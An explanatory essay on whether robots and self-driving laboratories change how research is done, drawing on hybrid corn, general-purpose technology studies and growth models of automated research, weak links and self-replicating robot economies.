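# Robots and the process of invention: how automation may change research and development

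## What it means for robots to change how invention is done

A robot is a machine that carries out physical tasks under the control of a program. Robots matter to the history of invention because people invent them and use some of them to invent other things.

Unimate, the first industrial robot, is an example of a robot as an invention. George Devol applied for the patent behind it in 1954, and General Motors put a Unimate on an assembly line in New Jersey in 1961. Industrial robots are reprogrammable mechanical arms that move along three or more axes and do production work, usually a fixed set of tasks. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026), an industry association, counted 5 million of them in the world's factories in 2025, and factories installed more than 600,000 that year.

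People used the robot Adam to invent, or at least to discover, whereas a factory robot makes things that somebody has already designed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam as the first machine to find new scientific knowledge through cycles of hypothesis and physical experiment, which it carried out on the genes of yeast.

A robot that welds car bodies more cheaply lowers the cost of cars, but that gain is complete once every car plant has one. A robot that helped people invent new cars, drugs or alloys faster would keep adding to output for as long as the faster pace lasted.

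### Methods of invention and general-purpose technologies

Economists took the main idea here from *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), a study of why farmers in some American states took up hybrid seed years before farmers in others. To make a hybrid, a breeder pollinates corn plants with their own pollen for four or more years and discards the poor lines. The surviving inbred lines are weaker than ordinary corn, but crossing two unrelated lines restores the vigour, and some of the crosses are markedly better than the varieties the breeder started from.

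G.H. Shull suggested crossing inbred lines of corn in 1908, but the method was little use to farmers. The crossed seed had to grow on one of the weak inbred parents, so it was scarce, very expensive and the wrong size for planting machinery. Ten years later Donald Jones solved the seed problem by proposing the double cross, a cross between two plants that were themselves crosses. Commercial hybrids followed in the 1930s. In Iowa the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed rose from 6 per cent in 1935 to 90 per cent in 1940.

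Hybrid corn was what Griliches called "an invention of a method of inventing", a procedure for breeding a superior corn for a particular locality, and breeders had to repeat it for each new locality. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that hybrids raised yields by 15 to 20 per cent. Parts of Iowa and northern Illinois had a tenth of their corn acreage under hybrids in 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that share until after 1948. Much of that delay was due to a lack of supply. Seed companies went first to the areas with the biggest markets, and the southern experiment stations produced few important hybrids before the mid-1940s, so until then southern farmers had hardly any good hybrids to buy.

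A method of invention can be very valuable and still produce nothing in a given place until someone adapts it to local conditions. Laboratory robots have the same problem. *Virtual Laboratories* (2025), a paper on research workflows, observes that the best robot scientists still handle narrowly defined tasks, and that setting one up in a new discipline takes a lot of new automation work.

*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) gives three criteria for a general-purpose technology: many sectors use it, it has room to keep improving, and improvements in it make research more productive in the sectors that use it. Its examples include the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. A technology can meet the last criterion without being a method of invention. The electric motor, for example, gave the makers of washing machines and vacuum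 cleaners a new component to design around, but arguably did little to change how they designed.

A technology can also be a method of invention without being general. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) give the example of the OncoMouse, a genetically engineered research mouse that changed how biomedical researchers work but has no obvious relevance to aerospace or energy. Optical lenses were both general and a method of invention. They were useful as spectacles, and their use in microscopes and telescopes opened whole fields of research.

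### One research project, step by step

Suppose a chemist wants to know which oxidant (a compound that takes electrons from another) works best in a reaction, and how much of it to use. The project has six steps, and machines can now do much of the work in most of them.

| Step | In the search for an oxidant | Who or what can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Which oxidant, in what amount, suits this reaction? | A person; a program can propose narrower questions inside a field that people have picked |
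| Design a test | List the combinations to try and the limits to stay within | A person or a program |
| Run it | Mix each combination in its own small well | A robot or a person |
| Measure | Put a sample from each well through an instrument that separates and weighs the molecules | An instrument, which a robot or a person loads |
| Interpret | Work out which wells reacted well and which samples failed | A program or a person |
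| Choose again | Pick the next well or combination, or drop the question | A program within set limits; a person beyond them |

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a real search of this sort. A software agent interpreted the measurements and chose their order, but was not responsible for preparing the samples. Researchers set the limits of the campaign and approved it before anything ran, and the agent could not change those limits or control the instrument directly. It flagged samples that had failed to transfer and picked a best oxidant and amount. A separate analysis of the instrument's signals gave the same ranking. When the developers replayed the stored data with a tight cap on the number of measurements, the agent reached the best condition sooner than a random order would on average, provided the cap was high enough.

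Laboratory automation covers the middle of the table, where machines pipette, mix, heat or measure, regardless of who picked the experiment. A self-driving laboratory adds the last two rows and connects them to the rest. King counts automated equipment as a self-driving laboratory once the system also picks the experiments and interprets the results, so that each round shapes the next. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) makes the same distinction between machines that repeat predefined operations and machines that use their observations to decide later experiments. A slow machine that tries four wells and uses the results to pick the fifth is therefore a self-driving laboratory, while a robot that works through a thousand wells overnight in a fixed order is only laboratory automation.

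Other writers use the term "self-driving laboratory" differently, which makes claims about such laboratories hard to compare. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) applies it across five levels, from assisted operation to full autonomy. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) reserves it for the top level, where the system also forms the hypothesis and no human intervenes. On King's scale of 0 to 5, his description of a self-driving laboratory fits level 3, where the machine runs the loop and people set the objective, the permitted actions and the boundaries. His definition is useful because one can check it against an actual laboratory by asking whether the last result determined the next experiment.

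People still do more of the work than the term "self-driving" suggests. King notes that present systems rarely invent new experimental techniques or decide for themselves which problems are important. People are also needed when robots slip out of alignment or when hardware or software fails, and *Towards a new paradigm* rates reliable recovery from such faults as still immature.

The table also raises the question of whether to credit the program or the robot arm for a gain. If a self-driving laboratory finds a good catalyst in 50 experiments where a fixed plan would have needed 500, the saving comes from the program that chose the experiments, since the arm would have carried out the fixed plan just as accurately. If the laboratory runs the same 500 experiments in a weekend instead of a year, the saving comes from the arm. Studies of these laboratories often report one combined gain, so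 a reader who wants to know what robots did for invention has to separate the two. The program and the arm do depend on each other, because a program that can use a new result every ten minutes is held back if a technician takes days to supply it.

### Three claims

People who say that robots will change invention may mean any of three things, and they need quite different evidence.

The modest claim is that robots make experiments cheaper. On this view, a chemist does the same search as before but spends fewer hours at the bench. Researchers can test this by comparing the cost of an experiment with and without the robot. Even where the claim holds, the effect on invention may be small, because slow steps elsewhere in the project can limit the gain. If mixing and measuring take a fifth of a project's time, a robot that did both instantly would let the chemist finish at most a quarter more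 projects.

A stronger claim is that robots make a new way of inventing possible, as double-cross breeding did. The chemist would take on searches that nobody would have tried by hand, or would organise the work around a machine that tests and re-plans all night. Evidence for this claim would have to show that research had taken a different form, not just that each experiment cost less, and preferably that the new form had led to inventions the old one was not reaching.

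The strongest claim is that robots speed up the progress that produces better robots. For this to happen, researchers must use robots in work that improves robots, and the gains must more than offset the extra effort that each new advance tends to require. Growth models express this second condition in equations. King lists chemical synthesis, catalysts, materials, formulation, protein engineering and process development among the fields where self-driving laboratories have worked. Robot design is not on the list, though a better battery or magnet material could contribute to it. The claim does not strictly require a new way of inventing, since very cheap experiments on motors and grippers might be enough.

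### The case that robots are mostly not a method of invention

The best-known argument against the stronger claims comes from Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (working paper 2018; chapter 2019), economists who expect a great deal from AI. They divide AI into three strands: robotics, symbolic systems (programs that reason by explicit logical rules) and learning systems, especially the many-layered neural networks of deep learning. They then ask whether each of several technologies is general-purpose and whether it is a method of invention.

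| | Not general-purpose | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Not a method of invention | Industrial robots, such as the Fanuc R2000 | Robots that sense and react, such as autonomous vehicles |
| A method of invention | Fixed algorithms, such as those behind functional brain scans | Deep learning |

Both kinds of robot sit in the top row. Factories program an industrial robot precisely for one task in a tightly controlled setting, often inside a cage, and Cockburn and colleagues suggest that such a machine is closer to a sophisticated machine tool than to anything with much AI in it. More responsive robots had arrived by the time they wrote, but these too were used mainly for specialised production work. Laboratory equipment was also becoming more automated. The three economists accept that this makes research more productive and, in the terms used above, makes experiments cheaper, but they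 deny that robots had changed how researchers look for new things.

Deep learning, they argue, had begun to change how invention is done. Difficulty with classification and prediction holds back many kinds of research, and neural networks can do both in fields as different as drug discovery and radiology. Their main example is Atomwise, a start-up that used neural networks to predict which molecules would be biologically active, so that chemists could consider far more candidates than they could test. Much research is a search in which each try takes a lot of skilled labour, and deep learning promised to reduce that labour.

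They also give exceptions. Robotic space probes have been a very important tool of planetary science, and automated remote sensing, which collects data at huge scale or in places people cannot easily go, may transform some fields. They think robotics might yet become a general-purpose technology if picking robots and autonomous vehicles bring it into use outside factories. They hedge their central claim, saying that advances in robotics are "not (yet) centrally connected" to how researchers might innovate across multiple domains.

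The data behind the argument are 95,840 scientific publications from 1990 to 2015, sorted into strands by keyword, and 13,615 American patents issued from 1990 to 2014. Learning systems account for 61 per cent of the publications, robotics for about 22 per cent and symbolic systems for about 12 per cent. Robotics leads among the patents with about 40 per cent, against 28 per cent for learning. After 2009, both robotics and learning papers appeared more often in journals outside computer science, but the rise was steeper and lasted longer for learning.

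The breakdown by subject is more favorable to robotics than the chapter's conclusions are. Between 2004–2006 and 2013–2015, the number of robotics papers fell from 1,431 to 1,322 in computer science and from 653 to 401 in telecommunications, but rose from 36 to 225 in materials science, from 24 to 92 in chemistry and from 33 to 65 in biology. Across the ten subjects outside computer science and telecommunications, robotics papers grew from 353 to 861, a factor of 2.4. Learning papers in the same ten subjects grew by a factor of 1.8, though from a much larger base, and in 2013–2015 they still outnumbered robotics papers by more than five to one.

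This does not show that chemists are taking up robots, because the keywords for robotics include "computer vision", "sensor network" and "sensor data fusion", so a materials paper about a network of strain gauges could be counted as robotics. The keywords can also miss papers that relied on robots, since a laboratory that uses a pipetting robot every day has no reason to list it as a keyword. The patents show that companies invent robots, but they provide very little evidence about whether anyone uses robots to invent other things.

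More fundamentally, the counts help answer only one of the table's two questions, whether a technology is general-purpose. Papers spreading across subjects are evidence that it is, and Cockburn and colleagues claim support only for that hypothesis about learning. They rely only on argument and example to answer the other question, whether a technology changes the method of research, and their reasoning is weak in places.

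The phrase "across multiple domains" seems to set a stricter test for robots than for earlier methods of invention, because it requires a method to be general before it counts as one. The OncoMouse counts as a method of invention although it is used only in biomedicine, and hybrid corn, the original case, was a way of breeding plants. By the standard applied to the OncoMouse, a robotic laboratory that changed how chemists look for catalysts would qualify even if it were used only for catalysts.

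Robots also affect the cost of searching for new molecules. Predicting which molecules are worth making reduces the cost of choosing them, but the remaining expense is in mixing, heating and measuring, which robots can do. Hybrid corn offers a partial parallel. Shull had the idea of crossing inbred lines in 1908, but it was not practical until Jones's double cross made it possible to produce seed in quantity. The parallel is limited because the double cross was itself a piece of breeding science, whereas a robot arm only carries out what a program or a chemist has decided. Still, if a physical step is what stops a method from working in practice, a machine that removes that obstacle deserves some of the credit for the method.

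*AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) nonetheless still cites the classification to support treating AI as a general method of invention. Newer data mostly concern whether the "yet" still applies.

Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, used online job adverts from 2010 to 2019 to compare 21 emerging technologies. They measured how evenly the adverts mentioning each technology were spread across industries, how many of those adverts were for research jobs, and how evenly the research adverts were spread. In 2010 demand for robotics was still concentrated in a few industries. By 2019 robotics and telecommunications had the widest spread, and robotics also ranked near the top for research adverts. Machine learning did better overall, and under a tenth of the robotics adverts were for research,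 but Goldfarb and colleagues could not rule out robotics as a general-purpose technology. The "not general-purpose" label therefore looks dated, at least for robots as a whole. The adverts are much weaker evidence about methods of invention, since a firm advertising for a robotics researcher may design robots or use them to design something else.

*The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso, 2026) separates traditional robots from robots with AI built in, which earlier counts could not do. Guidetti and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of robot patents for terms related to capabilities such as learning and perception, and followed both groups from 1980 to 2018. Patenting of traditional robots grew gradually throughout. Patenting of robots with AI stayed low and erratic for decades, then climbed steeply from about 2010. Robots with AI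 were still a minority, with 7,626 patent families (a family is all the filings for one invention) against 50,733 for traditional robots. The 2018 table depends on treating robotics and deep learning as separate categories, but inventors had already begun to combine the two while Cockburn and colleagues were collecting their data.

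## Growth theory: when automated research speeds itself up

Robots might raise the pace of research once, or they might start a process in which each gain brings the next one sooner. According to growth economists, which happens depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find and how much of the work of finding them still requires people.

### The ideas production function

An ideas production function is an equation that relates the rate of new ideas to research effort and to the ideas already found. In a simple version,

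new ideas per year = S × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort (for now, the number of researchers), and β stands for diminishing returns to research. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate = S / A^β

Suppose the number of researchers stays fixed. If β is above zero, growth slows, because the same people achieve a smaller percentage improvement each year as A rises. With β equal to 1, for example, growth halves every time technology doubles. If β is zero, growth stays steady, as Paul Romer assumed in an influential 1990 model. If β is below zero, old ideas help so much with new ones that growth accelerates without limit.

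Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of researchers had risen greatly without raising the growth rate, which suggests that β is above zero. In that case, growth continues only if research effort keeps growing. If effort grows by n per cent a year, technology eventually grows by n/β per cent a year, the rate at which the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If β is 2, the number of researchers must grow by 4 per cent a year to keep technology growing at 2 per cent.

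Automation gives research effort another way to grow. Suppose machines do all the research, and better technology provides more or faster machines, so that S rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(1 − β), so growth accelerates if β is below 1, rather than only if it is below zero.

| Diminishing returns (β) | Fixed number of human researchers | Machine researchers that grow in proportion to A |
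|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Growth fades | Growth fades |
| Exactly 1 | Growth fades | Growth stays steady |
| Between 0 and 1 | Growth fades | Growth explodes |
| Exactly 0 | Growth stays steady | Growth explodes |
| Below 0 | Growth explodes | Growth explodes |

In the right-hand column, "explodes" means that technology becomes infinite in a finite time, which economists call a singularity. If β is 0.5 and technology starts out growing at 2 per cent a year, growth reaches 4 per cent after 50 years and 8 per cent after 75. Each doubling of the growth rate takes half as long as the one before, so the equation gives infinite technology in year 100. No real economy could reach that point, so the equation must stop describing the world some time earlier, and the acceleration before then is the interesting part.

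### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) estimated β in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort behind it, and measured that effort as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers.

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years, or roughly 35 per cent growth a year. Keeping up that pace eventually took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by nearly 7 per cent a year. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has not risen, and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5 per cent a year.

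β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips, where research took more and more people but produced enormous progress, β is 7 divided by 35, or 0.2. For the whole economy, where technology grew much more slowly, it is 3.1. Each doubling of chip density therefore raises the effort needed for the next year's growth by about 15 per cent, while each doubling of productivity in the whole economy multiplies it by more than eight.

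These figures describe research by people, and β might be different for machines. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, discuss two reasons why ideas get harder to find. One is the burden of knowledge, which means that researchers have to learn more and more before they reach the frontier. A machine that can absorb far more of the literature than a person might escape that burden. The other is fishing out, which means that researchers find the easy ideas first. A better searcher does not help in the same way with this problem because, as they put it, "it would not change what is in the pond". The historical data cannot separate the two reasons, so it is unclear how much of the measured β would carry over to an automated laboratory.

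### Passing research tasks from people to capital

The right-hand column of the table shows the case where machines do all the research. Aghion and colleagues also work out what happens before research is fully automated. They divide research into many tasks, such as sequencing genomes, trying out reactions and analysing data. Capital, meaning machines paid for out of the economy's output, does the automated tasks, and people do the rest.

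The results depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below one, the tasks are complements, and a shortage of any one limits total output. Aghion and colleagues treat this as the natural case. If the elasticity were above one, researchers would not be necessary, and accumulating capital would make growth explode even without automation.

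If the elasticity is below one and machines take over some research tasks in a one-time shift, technology reaches a higher level than it otherwise would have. But as long as β is above zero, technology's long-run growth rate returns to what it was, because capital becomes plentiful and the remaining human tasks limit growth.

Automation has a larger effect when it continues year after year. If 1,000 researchers are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each task has ten people. Once machines do half of the tasks, each remaining task has 20 people, and after another halving each has 40. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the number of people per task grows exponentially, even without new hiring. Long-run growth is higher for as long as this lasts, but it is steady and does not explode.

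Full automation removes the human tasks altogether. New ideas then depend on capital and on existing ideas; new ideas raise output, and higher output pays for more capital. With β below 1, technology becomes infinite in finite time. Automating only the production of goods gives a milder result, in which growth rates keep rising but output stays finite at every date. (An economy whose machines can build more machines can also grow quickly without new ideas, a case that Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review.)

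Growth can explode without full automation. If the elasticity is exactly one, more of one task can always make up for a shortage of another, though less and less efficiently. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, machines do half of the tasks in production and half of those in research, β is one half, and growth still explodes as long as new ideas raise output strongly enough. The result holds, although Philip Trammell later found a mistake in their proof. He supplied a correct one, and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro has since produced another.

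Whether automated research speeds itself up therefore depends more on the elasticity of substitution between tasks than on the share of tasks that machines do. Automating half of the tasks can be enough if the elasticity is one, but if it is below one, even a fixed 99 per cent is not enough, because the remaining 1 per cent still runs at human speed and limits the whole process.

Aghion and colleagues also point out that an essential task can hold growth back even when a machine does it. Computers became about a hundred billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, while power plants improved modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much better they can get. If both are essential, growth eventually depends on how much power plants improve. Likewise, if a superintelligent program had to wait for physical work, growth would depend on how fast that work could be done. Aghion and colleagues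 consider it uncontroversial that physical tasks are essential to output, so the open question for them is whether such a program could find ways to speed those tasks up.

They add that growth can slow down if machines do the first step of every innovation almost instantly and people must do the next. Another product then soon displaces each new one, so people see little reward for their part and put less effort into it.

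### Weak links

Jones has since developed the point about essential tasks, which he calls weak links. The standard illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed while nearly everything else worked. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes another example from Jones. A desktop computer now has around 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is clearly not 100 million times as productive. Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that in research, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

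Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, cite Jones's calculation that unlimited automation of all cognitive labour, which accounts for about a third of the American economy, would raise output by only 50 per cent. If a third of the work becomes free and the other two thirds costs what it did before, the same resources buy one and a half times as much.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to quantify weak links using American data. In their model, either people or capital can do each task, and automation means switching from people to capital, as car plants did when they moved spot-welding and spray-painting to industrial robots. The two cost the same at the moment of switching, so there is no immediate gain. The gain comes afterwards, as machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that capital's productivity in a given task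 has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their existing machines, 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

This finding suggests that a laboratory gains more from a robot that takes over a job people were still doing than from a better version of a robot that already does its job.

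Jones and Tonetti then ran the model forward, with machines taking over tasks in research as well as in production. If automation follows the pattern of American business in general, yearly growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy automates the way the computer industry has, growth explodes, though income does not become infinite until around 2060. Both runs include weak links, but they differ in how fast the economy gets rid of them.

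Their data on past automation are less solid than the model. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks industries had automated and when, a step they call "heroic", and they label the draft preliminary. The model's dates depend on those data, but the qualitative result, that complementary tasks slow an acceleration down, does not. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to this slowing effect, since economists tend to see weak links as serious constraints on growth.

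### A network of software, hardware and general research

The models so far have a single stock of ideas, but in practice progress in some fields speeds up research in others. Better chips help people write software, for example, and better software helps people design chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this as a network of research sectors, chiefly software, hardware and the general research behind everything else. The model has a technological feedback loop, in which progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns.

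One can work through a simplified version of the condition by hand. Their estimates of β are 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. The hardware and general research estimates are the figures derived above for chips and the whole economy, respectively.

We can treat the machines that do research as a workforce whose effective size is the quality of the software, times the quality of the hardware, times the amount of capital. If this workforce grows by 1 per cent and machines do a share f of the tasks in a field, research effort in that field grows by f per cent. Under the earlier rule, technology grows at the growth rate of research effort divided by β, so the field's technology improves by f/β per cent.

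| What improves | Extra growth from 1 per cent more machine workers |
|---|---|
| Software | f ÷ 1 = 1.00 f |
| Hardware | f ÷ 0.2 = 5.00 f |
| Capital, through general research | f ÷ 3.1 ÷ 0.6 = 0.54 f |
| Capital, through automated production | 1.00 f |
| Total | 7.54 f |

The 0.6 is labour's share of income. General research raises output directly, and the higher output pays for more capital, which raises output again. Capital's share of income is 0.4, so the rounds of reinvestment add up to a multiplier of 1 ÷ 0.6. The fourth row covers the case where machines also do a share f of the work people used to do in producing goods.

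If the total is above 1, a 1 per cent increase in machine workers leads to a further increase of more than 1 per cent, and growth accelerates. That happens when f is above 1 ÷ 7.54, or 13 per cent. If automation is limited to software and hardware research, the total is 6f and the threshold is 17 per cent. If it is limited to hardware research, the total is 5f and the threshold is 20 per cent.

Fully automating software research alone brings the total to exactly 1, the borderline between steady and explosive growth, which is why small amounts of automation elsewhere matter so much. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues combine full automation of software research with 5 per cent automation in other sectors and get a singularity within six years. By the arithmetic above, the 5 per cent raises the total from 1 to about 1.33.

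Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which draws on related mathematics by two of the same economists, puts the chance that each loop alone could sustain an acceleration at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These figures are judgements, but their order makes sense. The two loops with better odds involve physical things and are also likely to be slower.

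The thresholds mark only where acceleration starts, and an economy just past 13 per cent would accelerate very slowly. They also assume an elasticity of one between human and machine tasks. If the elasticity is below one and the automated share stays fixed, neither 13 per cent nor 90 per cent is enough, for the reason Aghion and colleagues give. Davidson and colleagues report that, even with an elasticity below one, bottlenecks do not overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. People then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and no single task stays scarce for long. Their answer to the weak-links argument therefore works only if machines can take over the awkward tasks as readily as they took over the easy ones.

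For the subject of robots, the condition's biggest gap is that it does not treat physical experiments separately. Under the condition, doubling software quality doubles the effective workforce at the laboratory bench just as it does in programming. But better software will not make a cell culture grow twice as fast or halve the time a furnace takes to cool. It may let the laboratory run fewer cultures or firings, but that is a different kind of gain and is likely to run out sooner.

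### The bench as the scarce input

In the theory, robots automate the tasks that software alone cannot do. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) uses a model to show why the value of these robots depends on how good the software is.

They treat invention as a search through a huge set of combinations, such as all the molecules one could build from a list of parts. With N parts, each either included or left out, there are 2^N combinations. A predictive model, which may be a scientist's intuition or a neural network, gives each combination a probability of success. The inventor tests the combinations in order of probability, starting with the highest, and stops after a success or when the next candidate is too unlikely to succeed to justify the cost of a test.

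Suppose a successful drug candidate is worth $1 million and a test costs $50,000, so a test is worth running if the chance of success is at least 5 per cent. With the old method, ten candidates each have a 6 per cent chance and all the others have less than 5 per cent. The search succeeds 46 per cent of the time and takes 7.7 tests on average.

A better predictive model might single out three candidates with a 30 per cent chance each and rule out all the others. The search would then succeed 66 per cent of the time and take only 2.2 tests on average. A different improvement might find 30 candidates with a 10 per cent chance each, so that the search succeeds 96 per cent of the time and takes an average of 9.6 tests. Agrawal and colleagues prove more generally that better prediction can either raise or lower the number of tests worth running.

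Better software therefore raises the value of running the best tests, though it does not always leave a laboratory with more tests to do. Testing a candidate with a 6 per cent chance of success has an expected payoff of $60,000, which barely covers the cost of the test, while testing one with a 30 per cent chance has an expected payoff of $300,000. A company with many of these stronger candidates and one slow laboratory would pay a lot for a faster laboratory. Testing then becomes the scarce input, and Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the gains from AI may not appear without large investments in testing capacity.

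The speed of a test also affects how people organise research. If each test takes a month, running ten in sequence takes up to ten months, so the inventor may prefer to run all ten at once. That saves time but wastes tests, because nobody can stop after an early success or use one result to pick the next candidate. If each test takes an hour, testing in sequence adds almost no time and avoids the waste. Agrawal and colleagues show that there are two coherent arrangements, slow tests in parallel and fast tests in sequence, and that a laboratory can get stuck in the slow one because leaving it means changing several things at once. They describe self-driving laboratories as the extreme form of the fast, sequential arrangement. Ordinary laboratory automation, which runs a fixed list of tests, only speeds up the parallel one.

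In this made-up example, half of a project's time goes to thinking (choosing, designing, interpreting) and half to bench work. The table gives the speed of the whole project compared with today.

| | Bench work at today's speed | Robots make bench work five times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking at today's speed | 1 | 1.7 |
| Thinking ten times faster | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| Instant thinking | 2 | 10 |

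Without robots, instant thinking can at most double the speed of a project that is half thinking and half bench work. Robots that do the bench work five times faster cut that half to a tenth of the project's original time, which raises the maximum speedup to ten times. If thinking stays at its original speed, the same robots make the project only 1.7 times faster. Someone who tested them in a laboratory with slow human planning would therefore underestimate how much they could speed up research alongside a fast program.

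The table overstates how much robots can speed up research, because some bench time is spent waiting for a reaction, a culture or a heat treatment, and a faster arm does not shorten the wait. If two fifths of bench time is waiting and robots speed up only the rest, the limit with instant thinking falls from 10 to about 3.8. A laboratory can finish more projects per year by running many slow reactions in parallel, but each project still takes as long as its slowest chain of steps.

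*AI in Science* uses a different formula, in which scientific productivity is the product of four terms, one each for generating questions, ideas and designs, and one for testing. Agrawal and colleagues say there that a bottleneck at any stage can lower the output of the whole process. Multiplying the terms does have that effect, but it sets no upper limit, because a large enough design term can raise total productivity to any level, however poor the testing. When stages follow one another and their times add up, as in the table, slow testing does set a limit. The choice between multiplying terms and adding times involves the same disagreement about elasticity that divides Davidson and colleagues' simple condition from Jones's weak links.

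### Which assumptions carry the result

The claim that automated research will speed itself up depends most on the hardware figure. Hardware supplies 5 of the 7.54 in the sum above, because β for chips is only 0.2. If β for hardware were 1, like software, the 13 per cent threshold would rise to 28 per cent. At 3.1, like the economy as a whole, it would be 35 per cent. The 0.2 comes from several decades of data on transistor density, in one of the most successful technologies in history. Motors, gearboxes, batteries and grippers have no comparable record of steady doubling. A feedback loop that runs through robot bodies might face much steeper diminishing returns than one that runs through chips, so the chip figure should not be used for both.

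The elasticity between research tasks matters even more, but the evidence on it is indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Young (2025) of 0.4 to 0.5, which supports the weak-links view, but that estimate is for capital and labour in producing goods and services, and research may be more flexible. A chemist who lacks bench time can sometimes replace an experiment with a simulation, and one who lacks insight can sometimes run more experiments instead. That flexibility presumably has limits, since somebody eventually has to make the molecule and test it. An elasticity below one therefore seems the safer assumption for research that ends in a physical product, while a higher one seems more plausible for software.

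With an elasticity below one, the outcome depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Depending on that speed, the two runs by Jones and Tonetti give either growth of 2.5 per cent in 2075 or infinite income around 2060. Neither run uses data on laboratories. Speed-ups measured at AI companies are evidence about the software part of the loop. Evidence about the physical part would include what share of a typical project is bench work, how much faster robots make that work, and how much of it is waiting that no robot can shorten. The growth models take quantities like these as given, so the data have to come from laboratories.

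## Robots that build robots: growth calculations and the record so far

Automated research speeds itself up only if new ideas keep coming. Robots could multiply without new ideas, by building more robots to today's designs. If machines could do every job in the mines, foundries, power stations and assembly plants that supply a robot factory, they could double that whole chain of production, and the doubled chain could then double again.

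### Growth without invention

Existing factories cannot multiply like this because they need people to run them. A company that builds a second car plant needs a second workforce, which the first plant cannot produce. Robots that could do all of the work would remove that limit.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, gives a general rule for economies that can use their output to buy more of every input. If doubling all inputs doubles output, the economy grows at a constant rate, so a million robots take as long to double as a thousand did. If doubling all inputs more than doubles output, growth accelerates. If one input stays fixed, as human labour nearly does now, growth slows.

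On their own, robots that build robots would give an economy only a constant doubling time. An economy that doubled every year would still be about a thousand times larger after ten years. New ideas can make growth accelerate, because every factory can use the same idea but each needs its own robots.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such results are fragile, because growth eventually fades if returns fall even slightly short of proportional. The mathematics is right, but the fading can be slow. If output rises with the 0.95 power of inputs, each doubling of the economy lowers its growth rate by about 3 per cent, and after a thousandfold expansion the growth rate is still 71 per cent of its starting value. The speed of the first several doublings therefore matters more in practice than whether the loop could run forever.

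### Estimates from payback times

Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages of expansion in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. In the first, AI systems watch manual workers through cameras and microphones and tell them how to work better. In the second, robots replace the workers, and a network of factories, rather than any single robot, reproduces itself by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. In the third, very small machines take over, because small things are quicker to build. They estimate the final speed from biology, where fruit flies can double in number in days and rats in about six weeks. This is weak evidence about an industrial economy, because animals don't have to make steel or microchips.

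One estimate is that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Directing workers better would double output, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Running companies better would triple it, since top firms outproduce average ones by roughly that much. Moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. The product is 12, which the estimate rounds down. Multiplying the factors probably counts some gains twice, because top firms produce more partly by having good workers. Extra workers would also need more equipment, since twice as many people sharing the same lathes would not make twice as many parts.

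For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. One starts from American manufacturers, who produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. This ignores wages, roughly half of costs, but automatic factories could run day and night. Davidson and Hadshar expect the longer hours to matter more than the wages. They also suppose that AI management would cut the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4, and settle on an estimate of a year or less.

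The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months.

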